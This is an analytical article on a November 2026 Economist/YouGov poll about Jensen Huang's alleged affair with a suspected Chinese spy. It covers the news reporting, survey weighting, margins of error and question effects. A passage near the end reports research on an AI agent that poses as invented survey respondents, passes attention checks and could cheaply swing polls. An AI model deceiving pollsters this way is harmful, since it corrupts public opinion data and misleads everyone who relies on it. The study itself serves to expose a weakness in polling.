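# The November 2026 poll on Jensen Huang's affair and US national security

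## What had been reported about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that is the world's largest maker of chips for artificial intelligence. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that a Chinese businesswoman close to him, Alice Huang, was passing information to Beijing. Jensen Huang admitted on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, resigned on 11 November, and has since returned to the job. Two days after the resignation YouGov began interviewing for the Economist/YouGov poll, a regular national survey of US citizens that it runs online for The Economist. In that poll, which closed on 16 November, 54% of Americans said that the affair had compromised US national security and 17% said that it had not.

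The story was fifteen days old when the poll opened. Almost all the published claims about spying came from unnamed people describing classified material. [Fictional executive] had himself confirmed only infidelity, which is not evidence of spying. News coverage tended to conflate the two, and neither establishes what harm, if any, the United States had suffered.

### The people and the companies

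Nvidia's main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first designed to draw the images in video games. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which is also what training and running an AI model requires, so a company that supplied gamers came to supply AI developers too. AI tools such as ChatGPT run on Nvidia's processors, according to The New Indian Express' *An alleged affair with Chinese spy?* (2026). Jensen Huang, a 63-year-old native of Taipei, had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993.

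Jensen Huang was also close to President Donald Trump. According to ABC News' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's extramarital affair could cause collateral damage* (2026), an Associated Press story, the two first dined together at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in early 2025, and Trump began phoning him regularly about what AI could do for the economy. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026) credits Huang with persuading the administration to roll back tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China and negotiating a deal that gives the US government a 25% share of certain permitted sales.

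Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to Jensen Huang. Reporters found far less about her. *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) collects what they had by 9 November. An online profile, which the news agency AFP found but could not verify, lists jobs at the bank HSBC and at two Chinese broadcasters. According to documents compiled by the startup Tesari AI, she worked in the 2010s at a Shanghai investment firm with ties to the Chinese games developer 7Road, and in 2019 she sold 7Road a cloud business.

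Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, grew out of that connection. It began as 7Road's Singapore subsidiary and took its present name in March 2023, when Alice Huang became managing director and her own company became its sole owner. Megaspeed buys billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. Another company bought Megaspeed in November 2023 and she resigned soon afterwards, which is why reports call her a former executive. However, employees told The Wall Street Journal that she went on running the business, and one told the short-selling firm Culper Research that she was "actually still our boss". If they are right, she may still have been running Megaspeed without a formal title in 2024 and 2025, when she was seen on camera with Jensen Huang.

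Jensen Huang and Alice Huang were photographed together at least twice. A photograph released in June 2024 shows them in Taipei, and a source confirmed to Reuters that the woman was Alice Huang. The Business Times' *What to know about the China spy allegations* (2026) carried a picture of both at a Taipei restaurant on 22 May 2025. The pictures establish that they knew each other but are not evidence for or against the spying allegation.

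### Why the United States restricts chip sales to China

The most capable AI models need very large numbers of advanced chips, and developers most want Nvidia's. Successive US governments have reasoned that AI will matter for weapons and intelligence as well as economic growth, and that slowing China's access to the chips will slow China's AI. They have therefore imposed export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations. These rules apply to the hardware, which leaves a gap. As TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) explains, Nvidia may not ship its top data-centre chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips in a data centre abroad without importing anything. The Chinese internet company Alibaba did this as a customer of Megaspeed.

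*What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* (Tatlow, 2026) says that the Commerce Department, which administers the controls, loosened them over the year before the scandal, baffling many US national-security specialists. So a Chinese intelligence service had reason to be interested in Nvidia's chief executive even if he held no state secrets, because he knew the technology and had a voice in which sales were allowed.

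### The first reports, 29 October to 7 November

The New York Times published its first report on Thursday 29 October. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduces the report's opening passages, according to which American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. (An asset secretly gives an intelligence service information or help, and isn't necessarily a salaried officer.) Reportedly, officials already suspected her of helping China get round the export controls, and surveillance of her then revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang.

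For this the newspaper relied on people briefed on the surveillance, who would not give their names because the findings came from classified intelligence, and on other officials, industry executives and analysts. That is ordinary practice for reporting on espionage, and it puts the reader in an awkward position. One can judge the newspaper's record, but not the intercepts, nor how confident the analysts were.

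The most alarming part of the report concerned possibilities. The reporters wrote that the surveillance had raised questions about Jensen Huang's insight into Trump's thinking on chip exports and about whether Alice Huang was learning about Nvidia. Eleven days later, Scribner still found it unclear what she had given Beijing and whether she had obtained any of it from Jensen Huang. The coverage therefore described a suspected channel for secrets but did not identify any particular secret that had passed through it.

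Nvidia initially called Jensen Huang's interactions with Alice Huang "not unusual or unexpected", saying that a chief executive meets thousands of customers' executives every year. It maintained that customers such as Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets. He also told Bloomberg News that the ties to Megaspeed were routine, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Nvidia added that it was confident the government would tell it if any person posed a threat to American industry. This implies that nobody in government had done so, although the newspaper reported that the surveillance had begun more than a year earlier.

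A second New York Times report, on Friday 6 November, named the service as China's Ministry of State Security. People briefed on the surveillance told the newspaper that the ministry had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, according to Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). They said the aims were to learn more about American AI chips and potentially to influence Nvidia to push for its most advanced chips to be available in China.

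The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service. News reports often liken it to the CIA, though it also works inside China against foreign spies and perceived threats to the Communist Party. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who leads the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, told The New York Times that the ministry wants technical specifications and also wants to shape decisions about technology. TechSpot quotes him calling Jensen Huang "someone you'd want to influence". His view of the ministry's motives makes the allegation plausible, but it isn't evidence that the ministry recruited this particular woman.

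The same report also described business ties. It placed Alice Huang in a network of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang province that had used connections with Shanghai officials to move from mobile games into data centres. The network had also invested in a cybersecurity firm that belongs to China Electronics Technology Group, a big Chinese supplier of military equipment. Outsiders may be able to check these links, since investments tend to leave records. But a great many Chinese technology investors have ties to local officials or a state-owned group, and such ties fall far short of recruitment by an intelligence service.

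Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the company does not share classified information with customers and that customers do not ask it to press Washington over chip policy. He also pointed out that Beijing had been promoting Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's and strictly limiting imports of Nvidia's data-centre products. This last point is some evidence against an influence campaign, since Beijing would seem to have little reason to cultivate a lobbyist for imports it was restricting. It isn't decisive, because a government can protect its own chipmakers in general and still want the best American chips for selected users. It also doesn't address the alleged aim of gathering intelligence.

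Earlier reporting had called the relationship "close". The Financial Times then reported that US intelligence believed it was romantic, according to Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had affair with Chinese spy*, published on 7 November. The Tom's Hardware article leaves open whether the ministry recruited Alice Huang before she joined Megaspeed or after she already knew Jensen Huang through business. If it recruited her before she joined, it may have steered her towards him from the outset. If it recruited her after they met, it made use of an existing business acquaintance, and much of their earlier contact could have been what Nvidia said it was.

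The technology press repeated these reports widely, with weaker hedging. The headline of Moon (2026), *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, applied "reportedly" only to the recruitment and treated it as fact that a spy had targeted him. Anyone who saw the claim on several websites that weekend was probably reading the work of two newspapers, both of which relied on what US intelligence was said to believe.

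### Who in government had the warning

Some of the coverage respondents could have read concerned Washington's own conduct. According to the first report, Trump was briefed on the intelligence about a year earlier, around the autumn of 2025, and chose not to act on it. The reporters linked this to his reluctance to disrupt Nvidia's sales, which were helping to drive the stock market, or to complicate trade with China.

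TechSpot, drawing on the second New York Times report, dates the memo to the spring of 2026 and describes it as circulating among Trump's top policymakers. Its substance matched the account of the newspaper's sources, that Alice Huang's task was to learn about American AI chips and possibly to influence Jensen Huang. On 10 November Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that a national security warning about the affair had also gone to the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, and noted that the department cleared sales of advanced AI chips in May. Their report doesn't establish that officials cleared the sales in spite of the warning, since it leaves open what weight, if any, the recipients gave it.

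A day later, the New York Times reported that Trump had received intelligence in May, before he travelled to Beijing, about a romantic relationship, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*. Trump did not quite deny this. Asked when he had first learned of concerns about Alice Huang, he told reporters that they "could have been mentioned" and had made little impression on him.

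If the reports are accurate, the memo is the nearest thing to a written official assessment in the whole affair. It shows that officials took the allegation seriously enough to put it before people who made policy. Since the government had not released it, the public still had only descriptions of it, and a memo that sets out an intelligence judgement is no more reliable than the judgement.

After the second report, John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairs of three House committees, asked Jensen Huang to answer questions at a closed-door briefing later that month. In their statement, which Slashdot quotes, they called it vital to determine "the extent to which US national security has been placed at risk". They assumed there was some risk but treated its extent as unknown.

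### The admission and the resignation, 8 to 12 November

On Sunday 8 November, Jensen Huang wrote to Nvidia's employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, that there was no excuse for it, and that he took full responsibility. Nvidia published the full text as *A Message to Our Company*, and much of the later coverage is less precise. He did not name Alice Huang or mention a Chinese citizen, a customer or Megaspeed. He wrote that the board had opened an independent investigation into the security concerns "raised in news reports", that he supported it and would cooperate fully, and that he was committed to protecting Nvidia and supporting US national security. He neither conceded nor denied that any harm had been done.

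In his email, Huang admitted to an affair but did not name the woman. Journalists supplied Alice Huang's name, relying on press reports and on what US intelligence was said to believe. Scribner reported the next day that Huang had admitted to a romantic relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and mentioned only further down that he had not named her. Because the email came two days after the second New York Times report, it was easy to read it that way, and Huang wrote nothing in it to discourage that reading.

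The closest thing to a confirmation came secondhand, from the president. ABC News reported that Trump said that week he had spoken to Huang, who told him he had "absolutely no idea" that the person in question was a spy. Taken at face value, this is a denial of knowledge, but not of the relationship or of the intelligence officials' view of her. Nor would it rule out harm, since people can give away information to someone they trust without knowing whom that person works for.

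Nvidia's board issued its own statement the same Sunday, announcing an investigation led by a committee of independent directors with outside lawyers. The board expressed confidence in Huang and said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised. It said this before the investigation had examined any evidence, and the directors' findings came after the poll. On 10 November, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the investigation.

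Huang resigned soon afterwards. Accounts differ on the date, but Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed American companies must file with the US securities regulator after important events, records that the board accepted his resignation as president, chief executive and director on Wednesday 11 November 2026, effective immediately. Nvidia announced it on Thursday morning, before the stock market opened, and signed the filing that day, which is why most reports give 12 November. A YouGov question of 23 November put the resignation two weeks earlier, which looks like rounding, since the true interval was twelve days.

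Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's announcement thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions", but neither it nor the filing gave a reason for his departure. *"Diva Down:" Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that pressure on the board had been growing for several reasons, including a New York Times report that week of a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive. A board might well part with a chief executive over a relationship inside the company or a loss of investors' confidence, so the resignation should not be read as a concession about security. But respondents answered the poll's question within days of the resignation, and some may have taken it as a verdict.

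### Beijing, Megaspeed and Alice Huang

China's government rejected the allegation that Alice Huang was a spy, calling it "unsubstantiated" and "nothing but smears", according to ABC News. "Unsubstantiated" fairly describes what the public could see. But the denial is weak evidence, because a government would issue it whether or not the allegation was true.

Megaspeed's response was more guarded. In 2025 it had denied allegations that it routed large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese users in breach of US export law. When The New York Times asked about Alice Huang in October 2026, the company did not deny that she had worked for Chinese intelligence. It replied that its "current leadership" took the matter extremely seriously, that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation, and that it had told the US government it would cooperate. The company neither vouched for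 Huang, its former managing director, nor admitted anything. By 11 November the Justice Department's National Security Division was looking into both her and Megaspeed's sales and shipments.

Alice Huang herself had said nothing publicly. The Associated Press could not reach her, and neither could Tatlow, who tried her on WeChat and phoned and emailed Megaspeed. On 12 November The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reported, citing one source, that she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. Some readers probably took this as a sign of guilt, but it would also fit a Chinese citizen who had gone home to escape an American investigation and whom the authorities were bound to notice after two weeks of headlines. Her silence also has too many possible explanations to confirm or refute the allegations.

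This was what had been reported while YouGov collected its answers. *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Straits Times, added details of more than a year of tracked contacts between her and the ministry. It appeared on 23 November, a week after the last respondent had finished.

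## What the poll asked and what it found

YouGov interviewed 1,628 US citizens online from Friday 13 to Monday 16 November 2026. The headline of YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) gives 54% for yes and 17% for no. YouGov counts some respondents more than others when calculating its results.

The headline condenses the poll question, so its exact wording is only a rough guide to what respondents were asked. It refers to harm that has already happened ("has compromised"). Read strictly, that gives someone who thought the relationship had only created a risk no reason to say yes, though many people probably don't read surveys that strictly. The headline also presents it as fact that the affair was with Alice Huang, whom Jensen Huang had not named.

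### The other 29%

The two shares add up to 71%, leaving about 29% of respondents (28% to 30%, allowing for rounding), who almost certainly answered "not sure". This is an inference from how YouGov designs this survey. In the poll of 15–18 May (Economist/YouGov, 2026), seven of the first 31 questions were yes-or-no questions, and all seven also offered "not sure" or "unsure". Some questions with a scale of answers, such as how likely China was to invade Taiwan within a year, did not. A few people may also have skipped the question about the affair.

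It is ordinary for 29% to be unsure about this kind of subject. In May, 33% were unsure whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese ones, and 36% were unsure whether Chinese companies should share theirs with American ones. Only 11% were unsure whether President Trump was using his office for personal gain, but most people had long since made up their minds about that. The 29% did not say no, and the next section covers what people mean by "not sure."

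The yes side would have led however the unsure respondents had answered. If YouGov had forced them to choose and they had all said no, yes would still have led by 54% to 46%. If they had all said yes, the result would have been 83% to 17%. Neither extreme is realistic.

Among the 71% of respondents who took a side, 76% said yes (54 out of 71). Because this figure leaves out the undecided, reporting that "three quarters of Americans" said yes would overstate the result by more than twenty points.

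### How YouGov chooses and weights its respondents

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys for pay, rather than contacting random telephone numbers or addresses. People who volunteer for surveys differ from people who don't, and most of the method is an attempt to correct for that difference. YouGov (2025) sets out the steps in its method statement for a December 2025 poll in the same series. The November 2026 poll very probably followed the same steps, perhaps with updated targets.

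YouGov first draws a random sample of people from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large US Census Bureau survey that households are legally required to answer. YouGov stratifies the sample by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, so each group appears in its proper proportion. The people in this sample never see the poll. Their records serve as a template of the population, which might include, for example, a 60-year-old woman in the Midwest who has no degree and is registered to vote.

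The pollster then selects panel members so that the group as a whole resembles the template. The usual technique is sample matching, in which the pollster looks for the most similar available panel member for each person in the template. For the woman in the Midwest, that would be someone who shares her traits and has agreed to take surveys.

The match is never perfect, partly because some of the people YouGov invites don't respond. So the last step is weighting, or counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. YouGov again uses gender, age, race, education, region and registration, and adds how people voted for president in 2024, whether and how they voted in 2020, and which party they identified with.

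YouGov's target for the 2024 vote was 50% for Trump and 48% for Kamala Harris. As a simplified example, suppose that 45% of the voters in a raw sample had chosen Trump and 53% Harris. YouGov would count each Trump voter as 50 ÷ 45, or 1.11 people, and each Harris voter as 48 ÷ 53, or 0.91. In practice the weights have to meet all the other targets at the same time, so some respondents count for much more than one person and others for much less.

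Somewhat unusually, YouGov weights the sample by the party identification each respondent gave around 8 November 2024, just after the presidential election. The target is YouGov's estimate of the balance at that time, 31% Democratic and 33% Republican. Someone who was a Republican then but has since left the party still counts toward the Republican baseline, so the poll can detect the change. Weighting by current party to a fixed target would erase any real movement between the parties since the election.

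This political weighting matters because the question is about an executive close to Trump. Without it, the result could have shifted by several points in a week when Democrats were more willing to fill in surveys. But weighting corrects only for the traits on the list, which don't include how closely people follow the news or how much they trust intelligence agencies. If panel members follow the news more closely than other citizens of the same age, education and vote, the poll will have overstated the share of people with a firm view. That would tend to raise both the 54% and the 17% and lower "not sure", but it would distort the ratio between the two figures less.

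### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range within which a poll figure would usually vary through sampling alone. "Usually" means 95 times in 100, by convention. For a simple random sample, in which every citizen has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin depends on the share *p* and the number of respondents *n*:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

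With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 1,628 this gives 0.024, or 2.4 points. The lead needs a different formula, because yes and no come from the same people: a respondent who moves from no to yes changes the lead by two. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ it is

margin of the lead = 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) ÷ *n*)

With 0.54 and 0.17 the result is 3.7 points. (Journalists often just double the margin of a single figure, which is about right when nearly everyone takes one of two sides. Here it would overstate the uncertainty, since 29% took neither.)

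Both results are too small for this poll, because weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If a few people have very large weights, the result depends heavily on their answers. Statisticians call the size of this loss the design effect. The standard approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the number of respondents times the sum of their squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. If half of a sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half has a weight of 1.5, the design effect is 1.25, and 1,000 such respondents are only as informative as 800 equally weighted ones.

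YouGov's published margins of error already include this penalty, so one can calculate its size from them. The Economist/YouGov (2025) poll of 28 November to 1 December 2025 also had 1,628 respondents, and its published margin was 3.2 points. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of at most 2.43 points. The published margin is about 1.32 times as large, and the square of that ratio, the design effect, is about 1.74. The poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 940 people.

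The margin of error depends on how uneven the weights are as well as on sample size, and the weights are more uneven in some weeks than in others. The poll of 7–10 November 2025, Economist/YouGov (2025), had more respondents (1,663) but a wider margin of 3.5 points, making it only about as precise as a simple random sample of 780 people. The May 2026 poll had 1,549 respondents and a margin of 3.3 points. For the poll about the affair, 3.2 points is therefore a sensible estimate and 3.5 a cautious one. The figures below use 3.2.

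| Figure | Result | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, with weighting | Range with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 54% | ±2.4 | ±3.2 | 51–57% |
| Said no | 17% | ±1.8 | ±2.4 | 15–19% |
| Lead of yes over no | 37 points | ±3.7 | ±4.8 | 32–42 points |
| Yes, among those who took a side | 76% | ±2.5 | ±3.2 | 73–79% |

As far as sampling goes, the poll supports the statement that "most Americans" thought the affair had compromised national security, but only narrowly. The lower end of the range is 50.8%. The published 54% is rounded and could be as low as 53.5%, which would put the lower end at exactly 50% with the cautious margin of 3.5 points. A true figure below half would therefore have required a fairly unlucky sample, the kind that occurs a few times in a hundred at most.

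The lead of yes over no, 54% to 17%, is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. Even a much worse poll would be enough to show that far more Americans said yes than no.

The published margin of error assumes that the respondents behave like a random sample once YouGov has matched and weighted them. The formula relies on knowing each person's chance of selection, as a pollster does in a true random sample, but nobody knows the chance that a given citizen will join YouGov's panel. The margin therefore covers random sampling error but not any lasting difference between people who join panels and people who don't.

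### What the totals imply about Democrats and Republicans

The party figures beneath YouGov's headline come from another question in the same poll, about the data centres where companies run AI systems. Among Democrats, 61% said building new ones was bad for the country, compared with 33% of Republicans. Each party makes up only about a third of the sample, so the 28-point gap has a margin of error of roughly eight points after weighting. This is still a large difference between the parties over the industry that Nvidia supplies.

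If Democrats made up about 31% of the weighted sample, as in YouGov's targets, at least a third of the other respondents must have said yes. Even if every Democrat said yes, they would account for only 31 percentage points of the 54% who did, leaving 23 points to come from the remaining 69% of respondents.

Even if all of the 17% who said no had been Republicans, they would have made up only about half of the Republicans in the sample. Some Democrats and independents surely said no too, so it is very unlikely that a majority of Republicans did, though Republicans may have been divided or unsure.

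Within those limits, the gap between the parties could vary widely. In one invented case, 80% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 28% of Republicans say yes, which gives a total of 54%. Shares of 65%, 51% and 47% would give the same total. The party gap is 52 points in the first case and 18 in the second, so the overall result fits a division much wider than the one over data centres and also one a good deal narrower. A wide gap would not be surprising. YouGov's *Congressional Democrats are becoming less unpopular* (2026) reports that two weeks later, 64% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans called Huang's return to his post a bad idea. But that question concerned a decision in which Trump had been involved, and people could answer it without any view on espionage.

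The poll's crosstabs (tables that break the results down by party, age, sex and other groups) show that respondents also rated thirteen people, including Jensen Huang, as favourable or unfavourable (Economist/YouGov, 2026). The other twelve were politicians, officials and one commentator, Tucker Carlson. They included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had reportedly received a warning about the affair. A later question asked whether Trump should keep or fire Lutnick. The favourability ratings don't measure belief in the security claim, since a person can dislike Huang and still doubt that any secrets leaked.

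The tables list the question about the affair after both ratings and after a long series of questions on Trump's honesty, his possible use of office for personal gain and what Congress should investigate. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about official misconduct when they reached the one about Huang.

### How far to trust an opt-in panel

Researchers test survey panels by asking questions whose true answers are known from government records or very large official surveys. In 2023, Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited from randomly selected addresses. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the address-based panels. If a result of 54% were 5.8 points too high, the true figure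 would be about 48%.

Pew has some stake in the comparison because it runs its own address-based panel. Opt-in panels also vary a good deal in quality, and YouGov's record is better than the average suggests. In a 2016 Pew study, one of nine opt-in samples had clearly smaller errors than the rest, and YouGov later identified that sample as its own. It's fair to expect less than 5.8 points of error from YouGov, but rash to expect none beyond the published margin. There is also no official record of what Americans think about Jensen Huang, so nobody can check this result against a benchmark, as Pew did.

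Some of the error in opt-in surveys comes from bogus respondents, who click through the questions for the payment without reading them or lie about who they are. Courtney Kennedy and colleagues at Pew estimated in 2020 that such respondents made up 4% to 7% of the people in the opt-in sources they studied, against about 1% in address-based panels. The team also found that bogus respondents tend to pick the positive answer whatever the question, which is more troubling because their errors add up instead of cancelling out as random answers would.

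The best-known example of bogus answers in an opt-in poll is a December 2023 Economist/YouGov survey in which a fifth of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to young adults on its address-based panel, 3% agreed. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The figures in these studies were least accurate for young adults and Hispanic adults, apparently because many bogus respondents claim to belong to those groups. Any breakdown of the Huang question by age or ethnicity therefore deserves more suspicion than the total.

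On that question the positive answer was yes, so bogus respondents would have inflated the 54%. In the worst case, all of them said yes. If they made up 4% of the sample, the share of genuine respondents who said yes was 50 in 96, or 52%. If they made up 7%, it was 47 in 93, or 50.5%, and at 8% the majority disappears. This is a harsh assumption, because some bogus respondents will have chosen another answer and YouGov may well have fewer of them than the panels in Pew's study. But it removes nearly all of the margin above 50%, even before sampling error is counted. "Most Americans" is probably true, but "about half or somewhat more" is better supported by the evidence.

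AI has since made it possible to produce fake respondents who are far harder to spot. In a 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent that fills in surveys as a consistent invented person, with an age, an education and a matching writing style. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions pollsters use to catch careless people and bots. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

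Those polls were so easy to flip because the race was close. The Huang question had a 37-point lead, and creating that from a tie would have taken about 600 fake respondents who all said yes, more than a third of the sample. About 130 would have been enough to raise a true figure of 50% to 54%, and they would have cost less than seven dollars at Westwood's price.

Westwood showed what an attacker could do but did not measure how many fake respondents are in any pollster's panel, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with this poll. An attacker would also have had to get the fakes into YouGov's panel and then have YouGov select them. The November 2024 baseline helps a little because it uses answers that panel members gave two years before the scandal, which a new account would not have. It does not protect against a real, longtime member who lets an AI tool fill in the surveys and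 collects the payment.

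## What respondents knew and how the question shaped their answers

Almost nobody who took the poll could have known the answer, because the intelligence on Alice Huang was classified and Nvidia had only just begun its own investigation. This problem was more basic than any flaw in the sample, and even a perfect sample would not have fixed it. Yes answers therefore reflected something other than knowledge.

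News coverage will have led some respondents to believe that national security had been harmed. Someone who had read that officials thought Alice Huang was gathering information for China, and who trusted such officials, could reasonably infer some harm. A more literal reader of the same articles might have chosen "not sure", because the articles described a suspected channel but didn't report that any information had passed through it. A reader who trusted the board's statement would have said no.

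Others will have guessed, probably leaning towards yes. Pollsters seldom ask whether something harmless has compromised national security, so someone who had never heard of the story could take the question as a hint that something was wrong.

Other respondents may have answered yes to express disapproval of Jensen Huang's behaviour. He had admitted only to infidelity, and a question about security gave them no separate way to say they disapproved of it. Party loyalty could also affect answers. Whatever they privately thought, a Democrat might say yes to criticise President Trump, who had reportedly received a warning and not acted on it, and a Republican might say no to defend him.

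One person can do several of these things at once. But changes to a survey affect them differently, and researchers have used those differences to distinguish them.

### How many Americans knew who Huang was

In an April survey of 2,000 American adults, before the scandal, 45% said they were not familiar with Jensen Huang (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is*, 2026). Another 25% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of him, so only 30% had a view either way.

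His company was not much better known. In March, researchers at Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's panel which of ten listed technology and AI companies they had heard of, and only 54% picked Nvidia. Registered voters tend to follow public affairs more closely than other citizens.

Two weeks of headlines must have made Huang much better known than he was in April, when only 55% of adults knew who he was. In November, 71% of respondents took a side on the affair. If both surveys were accurate, at least 16% of Americans either learned of him in between or gave an opinion about a man they didn't know. These figures can't separate the two groups, but most of the 16% may well have learned of him from the scandal.

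A later Economist/YouGov poll, conducted on 27–30 November, included a direct measure of awareness. Its tables list a question on what people knew about Huang and Nvidia, followed by several on his return. By then his resignation and reinstatement had been in the news for two more weeks, so the answers would probably overstate what people had known in mid-November. People also tend to exaggerate how much they have heard when a pollster asks.

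Some people miss even very large stories. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026) surveyed 1,016 registered voters from YouGov's panel in December 2025 for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. Of these voters, 47% had heard a great deal about an incident near Venezuela in which a second US missile strike killed the survivors of a first, and 20% had heard nothing about it. A scandal about a billionaire and an alleged spy may reach more people than military news, but at least one American in ten had probably missed it altogether.

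People following the story encountered some imprecise wording. Newsweek published its *Poll of the Day* (2026), an online vote for readers, on the morning of 13 November, the day YouGov's interviews began. *Poll of the Day* correctly attributed the claim about Alice Huang to intelligence officials and called the affair an accusation, but then asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick should lose his job "over what looks like a major blow to American national security". Anyone who accepted that description already had an answer to YouGov's question.

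### Opinions about a law that did not exist

*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (George Bishop and colleagues, 1980) reports the classic test of uninformed answers. Interviewers told respondents in the Cincinnati area that some people wanted to repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had made up, and asked whether they agreed. About a third gave an opinion anyway. That share fell below a tenth when interviewers first asked whether respondents had an opinion on the matter.

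The Washington Post repeated the exercise in 1995, and 43% of its respondents took a position on repealing the law, which did not exist. In other versions, the newspaper attributed the idea to either President Bill Clinton or the Republicans in Congress. Partisans were more likely to agree when the idea was attributed to their own side.

In *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010), Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith argue that people who give opinions on unfamiliar issues work out what the question probably means and answer in line with their general outlook, rather than at random. Their study asked people in Britain about invented issues, and only a modest minority offered opinions. Those who described themselves as interested in politics did so more often than the rest, while actual political knowledge had a weaker, opposite effect. This matters for YouGov's poll because people who join survey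 panels may be more interested in politics than average, and interest alone doesn't stop someone from giving an opinion without knowing the issue.

The affair was a real story with heavy coverage, so these experiments apply only to people who had missed it. If that was a fifth of the sample, and a third of them took a side, as in Cincinnati, they would make up about 7 of the 71 points that went to yes or no. If they all said yes, 47% of Americans, rather than 54%, would have said yes with some knowledge of the story. These figures are illustrative, and YouGov almost certainly offered "not sure", which should have reduced the guessing. Still, a fairly small amount of guessing could account for the yes majority, but it would fall far short of explaining yes's lead over no.

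### What "not sure" takes away

In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured how much answers change when people are offered a "no opinion" option. In one experiment, in 1974, they randomly split a national sample and asked both halves whether they agreed that the Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. Interviewers told one half beforehand that not everyone has an opinion on such matters, and offered "no opinion" along with agree and disagree. They offered the other half only agree and disagree, though respondents could volunteer "don't know."

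| Answer | "No opinion" not offered | "No opinion" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 39% |
| Disagree | 35% | 23% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 15% | 38% |
| Agree, among those who took a side | 59% | 63% |

About 23% of the public, then, would take a side only if the interviewer didn't make it easy to decline. Shifts of around a fifth were typical across the experiments. The balance between the sides usually moved much less, as the bottom row shows.

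The same thing happens on YouGov's panel. In the ACLU survey, 17% of voters had heard nothing about the strikes on boats. Yet when a question about evidence offered two answers and no "not sure", every voter chose one, splitting 69% to 31%. By contrast, 37% chose "not sure" when an Economist/YouGov poll of August 2025 offered it in a question about whether electoral districts were drawn fairly.

On the affair, 29% were unsure. That figure would probably have been higher if a preliminary question had asked whether respondents had an opinion, because such a question is a stronger filter than an on-screen "not sure" option. If one in thirteen of the people who said yes had chosen "not sure" instead, yes would have fallen just below 50%. If a filter had removed another 10 points from the two sides in proportion to their size, the result would have been about 46% yes, 15% no and 39% unsure, with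 yes still leading no by about three to one.

However, some of YouGov's 29% may have had a suspicion one way or the other and not reported it. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education were more likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more often towards the end of a questionnaire. Offering the option did not make the remaining answers more consistent, as it should have if it had removed only meaningless ones. They concluded that many people choose it to save effort when they do have a leaning they could report. Tiredness may have had this effect in YouGov's poll, especially as the question came after a long series about Trump.

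### What people may have believed already

Uninformed respondents may have answered from their general views of spies, technology companies and China. YouGov asked the public two relevant questions that week in its daily polling.

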